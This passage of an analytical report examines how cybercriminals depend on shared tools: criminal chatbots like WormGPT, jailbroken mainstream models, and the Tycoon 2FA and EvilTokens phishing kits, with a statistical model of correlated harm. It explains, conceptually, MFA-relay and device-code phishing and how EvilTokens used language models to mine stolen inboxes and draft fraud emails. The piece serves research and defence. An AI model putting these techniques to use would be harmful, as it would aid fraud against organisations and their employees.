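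Only 1,102 of these posts and comments, or 0.30%, contained any of the 32 AI-related expressions on the researchers' list. "ChatGPT" matched 375 times, while WormGPT, FraudGPT, EvilGPT, DarkGPT and WolfGPT together matched 109 times. The true gap may be smaller, because the list leaves out newer brands such as Xanthorox and GhostGPT. The gap is still much wider than in the threads that Dupont and colleagues studied, where criminal and mainstream products came up about equally often. They searched specifically for malicious uses of AI, which would favour criminal brands.

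Sundriyal and colleagues also found that 62% of the AI content came from the hacking community. The communities for bank fraud and money laundering together had eight AI-related posts and comments. Bank fraudsters and money launderers may use AI without discussing it, but the forum provides no evidence that they depend on a common AI tool. The figures count posts and comments, not people. Fewer than 9% of the accounts wrote almost half of the collection, so a few enthusiasts could make a product look widely used.

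The Russian security company Red Security analysed more than 700,000 advertisements posted on underground forums between October 2025 and October 2026. According to CNews' *Red Security*, the number offering complete AI services, which combine a model with ready-made scenarios and tools, tripled in a year. These services now account for 34% of posts about AI-assisted attacks and fraud. "Dark" language models make up 40% of the complete services, or about 14% of all posts about AI-assisted attacks and fraud. WormGPT has the most posts of any brand.

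Posting an advertisement costs a seller very little, so growing supply does not prove growing demand, although Red Security treats it as proof. The tripling is compatible with the decline Hughes and colleagues observed, since vendors can advertise more while users talk about them less. The two collections also cover different forums and dates, and the Cambridge-led one ends three months before Red Security's.

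Another 12% of the complete services automate a large part of an attack. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* reports that most of the forums' advanced tools for automating attacks rely on open-source security testing platforms. Buyers with different vendors may therefore use similar software, which a count of advertisements may not show.

### Tycoon 2FA's share of blocked phishing

There is evidence that a single vendor of phishing kits had a very large share. Tycoon 2FA appeared in August 2023 and rented for $120 for ten days or $350 for a month, until Microsoft, Europol and their partners disrupted it in March 2026. It was not an AI product. Microsoft describes the kit's page templates, hosting and relay for stolen logins, but mentions no language model.

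The relay was designed to defeat multifactor authentication, in which a website asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. When the victim typed a password into a fake page, the kit immediately passed it to the real website. The real website asked for a code, and the fake page showed the same request. The victim entered the code, and the kit passed it on and captured the session cookie, which gave the offender access to the account.

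Microsoft's technical analysis describes a common control panel that gave buyers prepared login pages, attachments, web hosting and victim tracking. The kit did not send the emails, so each buyer had to arrange that separately. Some used another shared service, RedVDS, which rented out cheap virtual computers.

Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026) reports that by mid-2025, Tycoon 2FA accounted for about 62% of all the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked, including more than 30 million emails in a single month. If the figure is right, these attempts were extremely concentrated. The effective number of tools would be 1.9 if one rival kit were responsible for the remaining 38%, and about 2.6 if that share were split among many small sources.

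However, the percentage measures attempts, not offenders. Microsoft says that thousands of criminals used the kit, but not how many emails each sent, so a few heavy users could have sent most of them. The percentage also covers only attempts that Microsoft recognised and stopped, which leaves out messages that got through, attacks on people whom Microsoft does not protect, and probably most fraud by phone or text message. A kit with distinctive pages may be easier to recognise than its competitors, which would inflate its share of the blocked attempts. Microsoft does not explain how it calculated the percentage or give figures for other kits.

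The kit's share of the harm may differ from its 62% share of attempts. Microsoft links the kit to an estimated 96,000 victims since 2023, but without a comparable total for other kits, its share of victims cannot be calculated.

The effective numbers in this section therefore have different units:

| What offenders might share | What the researchers counted | Period | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
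| A criminal AI brand | Forum threads that name it (Dupont and colleagues) | January to July 2025 | 10 to 15 |
| A mainstream AI tool | Forum threads that name it (Dupont and colleagues) | January to July 2025 | At least 5.6 |
| A mainstream model to jailbreak | Posts with prompts or offers (Group-IB) | From January 2021 | About 3 |
| A phishing kit | Attempts that Microsoft blocked | Mid-2025 | 1.9 to 2.6 |

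Only the phishing row reflects attacks on victims, and it does not involve AI. It shows that thousands of offenders can come to depend on one vendor for something they would struggle to build themselves, in this case a working relay with constantly changing web addresses. Criminal chatbots, by contrast, compete with free alternatives.

### Who is missing from the counts

Most of this evidence comes from forums, and some offenders avoid them. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join and acknowledge that invitation-only groups may behave differently. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) argues that the most capable users of AI leave far fewer traces in open forums. Dupont's team did include vetted communities, and rated almost a third of the threads it studied as technically advanced, but members of those communities have good reason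 to keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves.

Hughes and colleagues reply that a useful tool would have produced a visible trade in add-ons, tutorials and support. This is reasonable for mass-market products, which need to attract customers, but Tycoon 2FA had a mass market and was still hard to access. Its operator sold it through Telegram and Signal, and turned away Microsoft's investigators because they had no trusted intermediary to introduce them. The operator of a criminal AI service with thousands of customers could be equally cautious, and a count of forum posts might then miss most of the service's business.

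Security companies can see some activity that isn't visible on the forums, but they also benefit when their customers are worried. Group-IB reports that the number of new dark-web threads with AI keywords in their titles rose by 371% between 2019 and 2025. Almost all of this growth came in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Group-IB counted 24,084 new threads that year and 23,621 in 2025, so the level has hardly changed since. In a more extreme example cited by Dupont and colleagues, a 2025 report from MIT's Sloan School of Management claimed that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI. Security professionals quickly debunked the claim.

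The same caution applies to Microsoft, which published the 62% figure when it announced its own action against Tycoon 2FA, and to Red Security, which sells threat intelligence. It applies less to Dupont's study. One of its authors works for Flare, but the conclusion that criminals were still experimenting would do little to sell Flare's services. Security companies' analysts also pose as criminals on the forums and have to post regularly to stay credible, so an unknown number of the messages in any study of the forums come from them.

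Forum studies also become outdated quickly. Dupont's data end in July 2025 and the Dread data in January 2026, just as Claude was becoming popular. In the first half of 2025, Claude appeared in only a fifth of the threads about mainstream tools, and forum members often described it as harder to jailbreak than its rivals. Within a year, Hughes and colleagues singled it out for mass adoption. Anyone using the 2025 figures to predict which company's decisions would affect the most offenders in 2026 would probably have picked OpenAI.

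## What it means for harms to be correlated

Sharing a tool makes offenders' harms rise and fall together only if the tool works better at some times than at others. So even if most offenders depended on one company, their harms would not necessarily be correlated.

In a hypothetical example, a vendor rents a phishing kit to 1,000 buyers, each with a 10% chance of defrauding a victim in any month. For simplicity, no buyer defrauds more than one victim a month.

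### Independence and correlation

Two buyers' results are independent if one buyer's success does not change the odds that the other succeeds. Both then succeed in 1% of months (0.1 × 0.1). If they succeed together more often than that, their results are positively correlated, and if less often, negatively correlated. The correlation coefficient r puts this on a scale. If p is each buyer's chance of success, then

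r = (chance that both succeed − p²) / [p(1 − p)]

Independent buyers have an r of 0, and buyers who always succeed and fail together have an r of 1. In the example, an r of 0.05 means that both buyers succeed in 1.45% of months instead of 1%, so when one succeeds, the other's chance of success is 14.5% instead of 10%. Someone watching only those two buyers would need many years to notice the difference.

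Among 1,000 buyers the effect is large. The average number of successes is np, or 100 a month, whatever the correlation. The usual measure of how far individual months stray from that average is the variance, the mean squared distance from it. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the count itself. One buyer's variance is p(1 − p), or 0.09. The variance of the total is the sum of all the buyers' variances plus a term of rp(1 − p) for each buyer paired with each other buyer. There are n variances and n(n − 1) of these pair terms, so

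variance = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)rp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

With 1,000 buyers, there are 1,000 individual terms and 999,000 pair terms, which is why a small r matters so much. If r is 0, the variance is 90 and the standard deviation is 9.5, so about 19 months in 20 have between 81 and 119 successes. If r is 0.05, the term in brackets is about 51 and the standard deviation rises to about 68.

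Another way to express this is to ask how many independent offenders would produce equally erratic totals. Relative to the square of the average, the variance of the correlated group is (1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r] / (np). For m independent offenders it is (1 − p) / (mp). Setting the two equal gives

effective number of independent offenders = m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With an r of 0.05, the 1,000 buyers are equivalent to about 20 independent offenders. Recruiting more buyers would hardly change this, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 20 here.

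### A kit that works half the time

To see where r might come from, suppose that the kit works in half of all months, chosen at random. When it works, each buyer has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others. When it doesn't, nobody succeeds. Each buyer's overall chance is still 10%, and the average is still 100 successes a month.

Two buyers now both succeed in 2% of months (half of 0.2 × 0.2), twice as often as independent buyers would, so r is (0.02 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.11. The standard deviation is about 100, and the effective number of independent offenders is nine. The average also describes actual months poorly, because the total is either zero or near 200.

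Within the working months, the buyers are independent. All the correlation comes from the switch between working and not working, which is the common cause. More generally, if a kit works in a share u of months and is useless in the rest, then

r = p(1 − u) / [u(1 − p)]

By this formula, the work each buyer does alone lowers r by making the buyers' results less alike, but it need not make their total steadier. If this work is so hard that a buyer succeeds in only 2% of working months, the overall chance is 1% and r falls to about 0.01. The total still swings between zero and about 20, around an average of 10, with a standard deviation of 10.5. Relative to the average, it varies as much as before. A low r between individual offenders is therefore weak evidence that their combined harm is steady.

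The length of the outages matters too. If the kit failed on a random half of all days, instead of for whole months, good and bad days would largely cancel out within each month. The standard deviation of the monthly total would be about 21, and r would be about 0.004. A kit that goes down every weekend causes almost no correlation in monthly totals, though it may cause a lot in daily totals.

### Average harm and spread

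A tool can raise the average amount of harm, make the amount more variable, or do both. Suppose that without any kit, the 1,000 buyers would each succeed in 5% of months, using methods of their own. Four situations are then possible:

| Kit | Chance of success | Average per month | Standard deviation | r | Effective offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% every month | 50 | 7 | 0 | 1,000 |
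| Strong and reliable | 10% every month | 100 | 9.5 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Weak and unreliable | 10% or 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.05 | 19 |
| Strong and unreliable | 20% or 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.11 | 9 |

The strong, reliable kit doubles the harm without creating any correlation. The weak, unreliable one adds nothing to the average, but it concentrates all the harm in half of the months, which are twice as bad as a month without any kit. Most victims would care mainly about the average, but the spread matters to anyone who has to cope with the worst month, such as a bank's fraud team or an insurer.

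The reliable kit shows why correlation is an imperfect guide to what defenders could achieve. Its buyers look independent in past records because the kit has never failed. Yet if a defender shut it down and the buyers went back to their old methods, harm would fall by half. Strong correlation in past results is good evidence of a common cause, but a lack of correlation may only mean that the shared tool has been stable.

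### Coordination and common causes

Harms can be correlated even if the offenders do not coordinate by planning together or dividing up the work. The buyers in the example may never have heard of one another, but their results are correlated because they rent from the same vendor. Coordination can even make correlation negative, for instance if two gangs agree to take turns attacking the same bank. Imitation can produce positive correlation without a plan or a shared tool, when one offender's success attracts others to the same fraud.

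Harms can also be correlated because the victims share a weakness. In the best-known argument about this, *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft's operating system and so had the same flaws. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. The worms Nimda and Slammer, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much" about the next target.

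Geer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of protection. Redundancy, or keeping spares, works against random faults. If one computer breaks, another takes over. It does little against a flaw that all the computers share, because an attack that can reach them all will disable the spares too. Protecting against a shared flaw requires diversity, or running different systems that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. They proposed that no operating system should make up more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry, and thought this would remove the danger.

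The worked example suggests that the report was too optimistic. If the 1,000 buyers divide evenly between two kits, each of which works in a random half of months independently of the other, the standard deviation falls only from 100 to 71. With ten equally popular kits it is still 33, against 9.5 for fully independent buyers. The trade association that published the report had campaigned against Microsoft during the company's antitrust case, although the association and the authors said they had reached their conclusions independently.

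Copies of the same product can also differ. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Microsoft announced in March 2006 that it would scramble the code in Windows Vista so that one attack would be less likely to work on every machine. A criminal vendor could likewise give each buyer different web addresses, so that blocking one would not affect the rest. Buyers of a single brand may therefore have less in common than they appear to.

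Applied to offenders, the Windows case is mainly a warning against attributing correlation to the wrong cause. A newly discovered flaw in popular software helps every offender who can exploit it, even those whose tools have nothing in common. Their successes rise together, then fall together as victims install the fix. Their successes also move together when a bank introduces a new security check, or in the weeks before a tax deadline, when fake messages from the tax office are more believable. Anyone who saw only the buyers of one kit might attribute all of this correlation to the kit.

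Researchers can separate the two kinds of cause by comparing the kit's buyers with other offenders who attack similar victims. If both groups' successes drop in the same week, the cause probably lies with the victims or their software, but if only the buyers' successes drop, it probably lies with the kit. Some causes are still hard to classify. For example, a change to a login page can break several competing kits at once because they all imitate that page.

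### Correlated losses in insurance

Insurers have studied correlation more closely than criminologists have, because their business depends on it. An insurer that covers many independent risks can predict its total payout fairly well and charge accordingly. It loses that advantage when the risks are correlated. In the early 2000s, fear of a "cyber hurricane" led reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, to stop covering computer-related losses.

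Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019), in *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis*, illustrate the effect of correlation with 200 insurance policies, each of which has a 20% chance of producing a $1 million loss. The expected total is $40 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $5.7 million, so a total of $100 million is practically impossible. They then let a common event, such as the discovery of a flaw in standard software, determine part of each policy's chance of a loss, while keeping the expected total the same. When that part reaches 30%, the insurer faces a real risk of losing $100 million, more than twice the $40 million it would collect in premiums if it charged only for the expected losses.

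The same mathematics applies to the 1,000 buyers, with successful frauds in place of claims. But in the insurers' case, the common cause lies with the victims rather than the offenders. Defenders also need not fear extreme months as insurers do, because a month in which every buyer fails is an opportunity for them if they can bring it about.

*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) separates correlation within a firm from correlation across firms. An attack by a disloyal employee may damage many of one firm's systems but does not usually affect other firms, so it has high internal and low global correlation. A worm can strike many firms at once. Offenders' failures divide the same way. An arrest ends all of one buyer's frauds but does not affect the other 999 buyers, whereas a fault in the kit stops everyone, and only this second kind of failure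 contributes to r.

Böhme and Kataria also tried to measure correlation, which earlier writers had mostly supported with anecdotes. They used records from honeypots, decoy computers that log the attacks they receive. Activity at 35 sensors around the world tended to rise together, including at the extremes. However, Böhme and colleagues point out that the sensors recorded attacks, not losses. The result shows that many targets come under attack at the same time, but it doesn't show that many separate attackers are active at once, because a single worm could reach all 35 sensors.

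### Common-cause failure in engineering

Reliability engineers faced the same problem in nuclear power stations, where safety depends on backup equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term "common cause component group" for components that have a high potential to fail together. These components are usually similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings.

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to model such a group. In it, a share β (beta) of each component's failures hit the whole group, and the rest affect that component alone. For example, if two backup pumps each fail on 1% of the occasions when they are needed, and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of occasions. If β is 10%, a common cause disables both on 0.1% of occasions, and separate faults disable both on another 0.008%. The total is nearly 11 times the independent figure,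 so a modest β removes most of the benefit of having a second pump.

For equipment that seldom fails, β and r are nearly the same. In the pump example, r is about 0.099. For offenders they can be very different, because offenders usually fail. Each buyer of the half-time kit fails in 90% of months. In 50% the kit is down, and in the other 40% the kit works but the buyer fails anyway. So β is 50/90, or 56%, although r is only 0.11. Two people could therefore measure correctly and reach opposite conclusions. Someone who asked buyers why they had failed might conclude that the kit determined nearly everything, while someone who compared the buyers' results in pairs might conclude that it hardly mattered.

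The engineering model is useful because analysts must specify what links the members of a group before assuming that they will fail together. Criminal buyers might share a vendor's server, a backend model or a checkout, and each can fail for different reasons. The engineering model's weakness is that it treats all components as identical and every common failure as total. The NRC warns that uncertainties in this kind of modelling can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common failures. This risk of overestimation is probably greater with offenders because, unlike pumps, they can react to a failure.

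### Buyers who differ

Real buyers differ in skill, targets and how much they need the kit, unlike the 1,000 interchangeable buyers in the example. Suppose that 100 skilled buyers commit half of the frauds and can switch to another tool as soon as the kit fails, while the other 900 depend on it completely. The average is still 100 frauds a month, but the skilled buyers still average 50 during outages, so the standard deviation falls from 100 to about 51. Measuring dependence by counting customers would give 90%, although those customers cause only half of the harm.

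Differences in the size of losses can hide correlation almost entirely. Böhme and colleagues cite 994 publicly reported computer-related losses at companies, with a median of $1.9 million and a mean of $40.5 million. The largest was $13.3 billion, which alone makes the standard deviation more than ten times the mean. If losses from successful frauds were equally uneven (those of ordinary phishing victims may well be less so), the monthly total for even 1,000 independent buyers would have a standard deviation as large as its average. With the half-time kit, the standard deviation would be about 1.4 times the average. The kit is just as unreliable as before, but r is only 0.001 when calculated on money instead of successes. A common cause is therefore likely to show up sooner in counts of victims than in sums of money.

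Buyers also choose different vendors, so the average r across all pairs of buyers depends on the effective number of tools, N. Two randomly chosen buyers have about a 1/N chance of sharing a kit. If the kits fail independently and their buyers are otherwise unconnected, the average r is about 1/N times the r among buyers of the same kit. For half-time kits, the average r would be about 0.055 if N is two and about 0.011 if N is ten.

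Offenders who use no kit dilute the effect further. If the 1,000 buyers of one half-time kit belonged to a population of 50,000 offenders, and the other 49,000 were independent and equally successful, there would be 5,000 successes a month on average. The standard deviation would be about 120, or 2.4% of the average, compared with 67, or 1.3%, if everyone were independent. Criminal chatbots have few known customers, so those customers' successes could be highly correlated and still have little effect on how much total crime varies from month to month.

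### Competition for the same victims

Offenders may also interfere with each other. The closest theoretical work on this concerns employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking, including the same mistakes. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

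Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two firms hiring from the same pool can both end up worse off by using a more accurate algorithm. For any level of human accuracy, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer to use whatever the other does, even though both would make better hires on average if neither used it. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the second name on the list, because the other firm has already taken the first. A separate evaluator would have assessed the candidates afresh and might have found a good one whom the algorithm had underrated.

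The proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each list's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, a firm must do better when the rival choosing before it uses a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions. The Plackett-Luce model never meets the first, and sharing the algorithm makes no difference under that model. The losses in the worked cases are small. With two firms and three candidates, the firms lose about 4% of the value of their hires in one case. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. A later analysis of a related hiring market, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), puts a limit on the possible loss and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a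 grave risk to overall welfare.

If many offenders use the same AI tool to pick targets, they may all pursue the same people and defraud fewer in total than if each had relied on their own judgement. The effect that Kleinberg and Raghavan count as a loss would then benefit the public. But this reasoning applies only to tools that choose victims, and criminal chatbots mostly provide text and code. It also assumes that a victim can be used only once, like a candidate who has taken a job, whereas several offenders can exploit the same stolen account.

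Competition can make r negative, but only slightly. Suppose that exactly 100 people fall for a phishing message every month and the 1,000 buyers compete for them. Each buyer's success leaves fewer victims for the others. The total has zero variance, which requires an r of −1/999, or about −0.001. The average correlation among 1,000 buyers can't be lower than this, because their results can't all be strongly negatively correlated with one another.

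Competition would not cancel the effect of an unreliable kit either. If there are only 150 available victims in a working month, the total alternates between 150 and zero. The average and standard deviation are both 75, so competition has reduced the harm without making it any steadier. Competition has more effect between groups using different kits. Victims whom one kit's buyers miss during an outage remain available to the buyers of a rival kit, whose successes may rise. The two groups' results are then negatively correlated, and total harm varies less than either group's.

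### The right comparison

Every example so far has compared buyers who share a kit with independent buyers, which may overstate how much correlation the kit adds. Without the kit, the same people might all use the same public model, as many forum members already do, and one change by that model's maker could affect them all at once.

Suppose the kit is a wrapper around a public model that is useful to criminals in 80% of months, because in the others its maker has blocked the current jailbreaks. If all 1,000 buyers used the model directly and together averaged 100 successes a month, the standard deviation would be about 51. If they instead went through a vendor whose own service is up in 90% of months, independently of the model, both parts would work in only 72% of months, and the standard deviation would be about 63 for the same average. The wrapper therefore adds about 12 to the standard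 deviation compared with what the buyers would otherwise have done. It would seem to add more than 50 if the comparison were with independent offenders, who have a standard deviation of 9.5.

A kit can reduce correlation. If everyone would otherwise use one public model, a market of ten kits with ten different backends spreads the buyers across more points of failure. But a kit may provide something its buyers could not get elsewhere, such as a working relay for stolen logins. Without it, they might turn to unrelated methods or give up, so the right comparison is with offenders who act independently or not at all. The effect on correlation is likely to differ between a chatbot with free substitutes and a phishing kit with none. It also depends on the period considered, because a buyer who would find another tool within a week depends on the kit only for that week.

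The comparison should also cover averages. A kit that doubles its buyers' success rate does more damage than the public model would, even if the buyers' results are no more correlated than before.

### What it would take to estimate r

The variance formula can be turned around to estimate r from a group's monthly totals:

r = [variance / (np(1 − p)) − 1] / (n − 1)

If 1,000 buyers together averaged 100 successes a month and the monthly totals had a variance of 4,600, r would be about 0.05. Calculating r requires the number of active buyers and successes each month, which vendors may know but outsiders seldom do. Counting registered accounts instead of buyers would distort the estimate, because one offender with five accounts would look like five offenders who always succeed or fail together, and unused accounts would look like offenders who always fail.

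For estimating correlation, a long period of records matters more than a large number of buyers. Böhme and colleagues note that correlations take more data to estimate than averages do. In the example, a month with 1,000 buyers provides 1,000 observations of individual success but only one observation of whether the kit was working. If a kit fails in one month out of 30, a year of records has about a two-thirds chance of containing no failure, in which case the buyers would look independent however many there were.

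The totals can also change for reasons unrelated to any common cause of success. If the vendor doubles its customers during the year, the monthly figures will vary a great deal even if every buyer is independent, so the estimate has to allow for growth. When a security company learns to recognise a kit's pages, the number of attacks it records can also jump overnight for all the kit's buyers, even if they have changed nothing. Victim reports or records of stolen money would avoid this detection problem, but they arrive later and are less complete.

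To isolate the kit's contribution, a researcher would need the same monthly figures for offenders who attack similar victims without it, along with the dates of outages, model updates and changes to the victims' software. The most informative events would be sudden failures unrelated to demand for crime, such as a vendor's server breaking down. The researcher would also have to follow individual buyers afterwards, because a fall in successful attacks using the kit could mean either that buyers have stopped or that they have moved to a competitor. None of the published counts of forum threads, advertisements or blocked emails includes all of this information, so the values of r used here are illustrations, not estimates for any real service.

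## Correlation in method

Two offenders whose successes look independent may still attack in the same way. If they do, one defence can stop both, which is a reason to compare offenders' methods as well as their results.

Offenders' methods can match in technique, infrastructure or wording. The technique is the trick that gets an offender into an account, such as Tycoon 2FA's relay. The infrastructure is the servers, web addresses and page code that carry out the trick, and the wording is what the victim reads. A vendor who builds a kit chooses the technique for every buyer, and usually much of the infrastructure. Buyers who use the same templates may also share wording, but a kit with a language model can write a new message for each victim.

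EvilTokens, on sale from February to September 2026, was a kit of this kind, and several security companies examined it closely.

### A real login page and someone else's device

EvilTokens abused a sign-in method that Microsoft offers for smart TVs, printers and meeting-room equipment, which have no proper keyboard. The device displays a short code. Its owner opens Microsoft's login page on a phone or computer, types the code and approves the request. Microsoft then issues the device a token, which it can use instead of a password. Because the approval happens on a second machine, Microsoft cannot easily tell whether the person approving the request is the one who made it.

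In device-code phishing, the offender requests a sign-in code and sends it to the victim with a pretext for entering it. The victim types the code into Microsoft's genuine page and completes the usual security checks, which authorises the offender's device. The offender never sees the victim's password. Steven Masada of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit warned in Help Net Security's *Microsoft disrupts EvilTokens phishing service that gave criminals access to 12,000 inboxes* (2026) that changing the password may not end the offender's access, which can continue until someone also cancels the tokens.

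The technique is older than the kit, and *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing*, by the security company Huntress, traces the idea back about six years. In February 2025, Microsoft (2025) described a group that used the technique behind fake invitations to Teams meetings, and judged with moderate confidence that the group served Russian interests. Early attackers had trouble because a code expires after 15 minutes and many people take longer than that to open an email. Microsoft explained in April 2026 that EvilTokens solved this by requesting the code only when the victim reached the phishing page. This requires a server that is always running and can communicate with Microsoft's login system. Many beginners could not build one, so they had a reason to depend on the vendor.

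### What the AI added

Buyers got 44 email themes, ranging from invoices to shared files, and an AI assistant that adapted the text to the victim's job. Microsoft saw lures about requests for proposals, invoices and manufacturing workflows.

The AI did more after the break-in. According to Microsoft, criminals used to need days or weeks to search a stolen inbox for opportunities, and EvilTokens cut this to minutes (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*). It summarised and translated emails, worked out who did what in the organisation and picked out conversations about money. It had ready-made prompts for finding wire transfers and supplier invoices, identifying the organisation's "money movers" and choosing the best people to impersonate. The chatbot could then draft the fraudulent message, and Huntress says it could write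 in the victim's own voice.

The French security company Sekoia identified some of the models behind these functions in March. According to Cisco Talos's summary of the findings, one or more of Meta's open-weight Llama models, hosted by the company Groq, scored each inbox by how much money it put within reach. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, translated the emails. The system then produced three fraud scenarios for each mailbox. Microsoft later confirmed that the kit used several models, but named only OpenAI as a provider.

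The AI could therefore make buyers' frauds more alike even while making their messages more varied. Buyers who chose the same ready-made prompt asked the same models the same question, and most of those questions were about payments. This remains a guess, because nobody has published a comparison of the frauds that different buyers later attempted.

Microsoft links EvilTokens to more than 12,000 inboxes compromised at over 10,000 organisations, or little more than one per organisation, before Microsoft seized the service's websites and British police arrested two suspects. The security company SpyCloud separately counted nearly 8,700 accounts on more than 6,500 corporate domains in 79 countries, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Dismantles EvilTokens, an AI-Powered Phishing Service Tied to 12,000 Compromised Inboxes*. Neither figure measures stolen money. Microsoft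 noted in April that offenders had followed up on only a subset of the many accounts they broke into, mainly those of people with financial authority.

The number of EvilTokens buyers is not public, but the operator's income allows a rough estimate. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase traced about $1.1 million in revenue through the operator's wallets between October 2025 and June 2026. If all of it came from first payments of $1,500, there were about 730 buyers. If each buyer also paid for three more months at $500 each, there were about 370. Some products cost only about $600 and some payments may have gone elsewhere, so the number could be higher. Still, EvilTokens probably had hundreds of buyers, while Microsoft attributes thousands to Tycoon 2FA.

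### Different emails, same servers

Huntress connected EvilTokens to a campaign that hit 344 organisations early in 2026. The Hacker News (2026) lists victims in the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Germany. The emails used different pretexts. Some invited the recipient to bid for construction work, while others imitated the document-signing service DocuSign, announced a voicemail or led to Microsoft Forms pages. Briefly's *Device Code Phishing Hits 340+ Microsoft 365 Orgs Across Five Countries* quotes Huntress's observation that all of them hit "the same victim pool" through the same servers. The servers belonged to Railway, a legitimate software-hosting company. One Railway address hit 50 organisations in a single week.

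According to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026), a later Huntress report said that no two lures were identical across hundreds of incidents. The company took this as a sign that offenders were using AI to personalise the wording.

Emails can meet the standard of "no two identical" with only trivial differences, however. Cisco Talos recovered two emails, sent about four minutes apart, that were nearly the same except for short random strings of characters. A simple program can add such strings without AI, and a strict comparison would count the emails as different. The emails were still carefully targeted, since they impersonated a real supplier of the company that received them and asked about unpaid invoices.

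The code of the phishing pages varied much less. *Device Code Phishing Campaign*, a post on a personal research blog, examined pages across hundreds of separate accounts with the hosting company Cloudflare. Of these, 404 were exactly 12,700 bytes long and the other 441 were exactly 12,716. The post concludes that a central source probably distributed the code and that the two sizes may be successive versions of one kit. The formula for the effective number of tools gives 845² / (404² + 441²), or about two equally common versions. The size of a page does not show who sold it, so these buyers may have used a kit other than EvilTokens.

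For comparison, the effective number of email themes in EvilTokens could not exceed 44, and Huntress saw hundreds of exact wordings. The contrast fits the idea that a kit fixes the infrastructure while AI varies the wording.

Two weaknesses in the evidence make the contrast less certain. First, Huntress identified the campaign partly by its hosting, so the incidents would be expected to share a host. The variety of the lures is more informative because that selection did not require it. Second, Huntress does not say how many offenders were behind the 344 attacks, and one buyer could have sent every kind of lure. ITPro reports that Cloudflare later found hundreds of accounts belonging to EvilTokens' customers, which suggests that the kit had many active users but does not show how many of them took part in this campaign.

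### Emails that differ but follow a pattern

Emails with different words can still make the same request in the same tone. Lin and colleagues found signs of this in the *Malla* study when they tested phishing emails on people. Participants recognised 78% of the emails written by criminal AI services as phishing, compared with 69% of other phishing emails. The services' emails were also more repetitive, with 77% making the same urgent request for personal information, compared with 30% of the others.

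The second difference, between 77% and 30%, is much more convincing than the first, between 78% and 69%. The second would be unlikely to arise by chance even with only 20 emails in each group. The first would need about 180 independent judgements in each group to meet the usual statistical standard, and more if each participant judged several emails.

The services in the study ran on 2023 models, so the test is weak evidence of how convincing phishing emails are now. Newer models write better, and a kit like EvilTokens can fit a message to the recipient's work. But the finding shows that a shared model can itself make offenders' messages alike. If hundreds of buyers give one model similar instructions, their emails may share a structure that an exact comparison of the words would miss. To test this on EvilTokens, researchers would have to compare its lures by what they ask the victim to do,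 and include lures from other kits as a control.

### Why one rule can stop every buyer

Suppose 1,000 buyers send 100 emails each, spread evenly across 44 fixed templates that they share. A filter that matches one template will block about 2,300 of the 100,000 emails, and a filter that matches all 44 will block every email. If AI rewrites every email, a filter that matches the exact text of one email will block only that email.

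Real filters also check the sender and the links, but EvilTokens weakened those checks as well. Its emails led victims through well-known hosting services used by ordinary businesses. The Norwegian security company mnemonic points out in its paper *EvilTokens* that this makes blocking sites by reputation less effective. Huntress found that the emails had passed through products from Cisco, Trend Micro and Mimecast. Checking the final login page did not help either, because it really was Microsoft's.

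Buyers could reword the email but could not change the technique, which relied on device-code logins. Microsoft recommends that organisations block these logins wherever they can. An administrator does this with a conditional access policy, a rule about which sign-ins the organisation's accounts will accept. Even if an employee believed the email, typed in the code and completed every security check, Microsoft would refuse to issue the offender a token. The rule works regardless of who sent the email or what it said.

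Disabling device-code logins also works against other vendors' kits. In March, Sekoia knew of no kit besides EvilTokens that combined device-code phishing with tools for exploiting the account afterwards, according to Help Net Security, but many vendors were soon selling the technique itself. ThaiCERT's *Alert* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national computer security team, counted at least 11 device-code kits in April and advised organisations that did not need such logins to disable them. By the middle of the year, Push Security was tracking 18, according to its *Device code phishing in 2026* (2026). Disabling these logins would also have stopped the group that Microsoft described in 2025, which attacked before EvilTokens existed. Sharing a vendor therefore cannot be the only cause of the similarity in technique, which extends well beyond any one vendor's customers.

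The main drawback of the rule is that some equipment needs device codes. IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) reports Microsoft's advice to limit any exception to the accounts that belong to Teams meeting equipment. An exception for the whole office would leave ordinary employees exposed to anyone who buys such a kit.

The rule also protects only the organisations that adopt it. If half of all targets block device codes and offenders can't tell which ones, each buyer loses about half their successes. That loss would be steady, so it would not show up in r, just as the reliable kit in the earlier example created no correlation.

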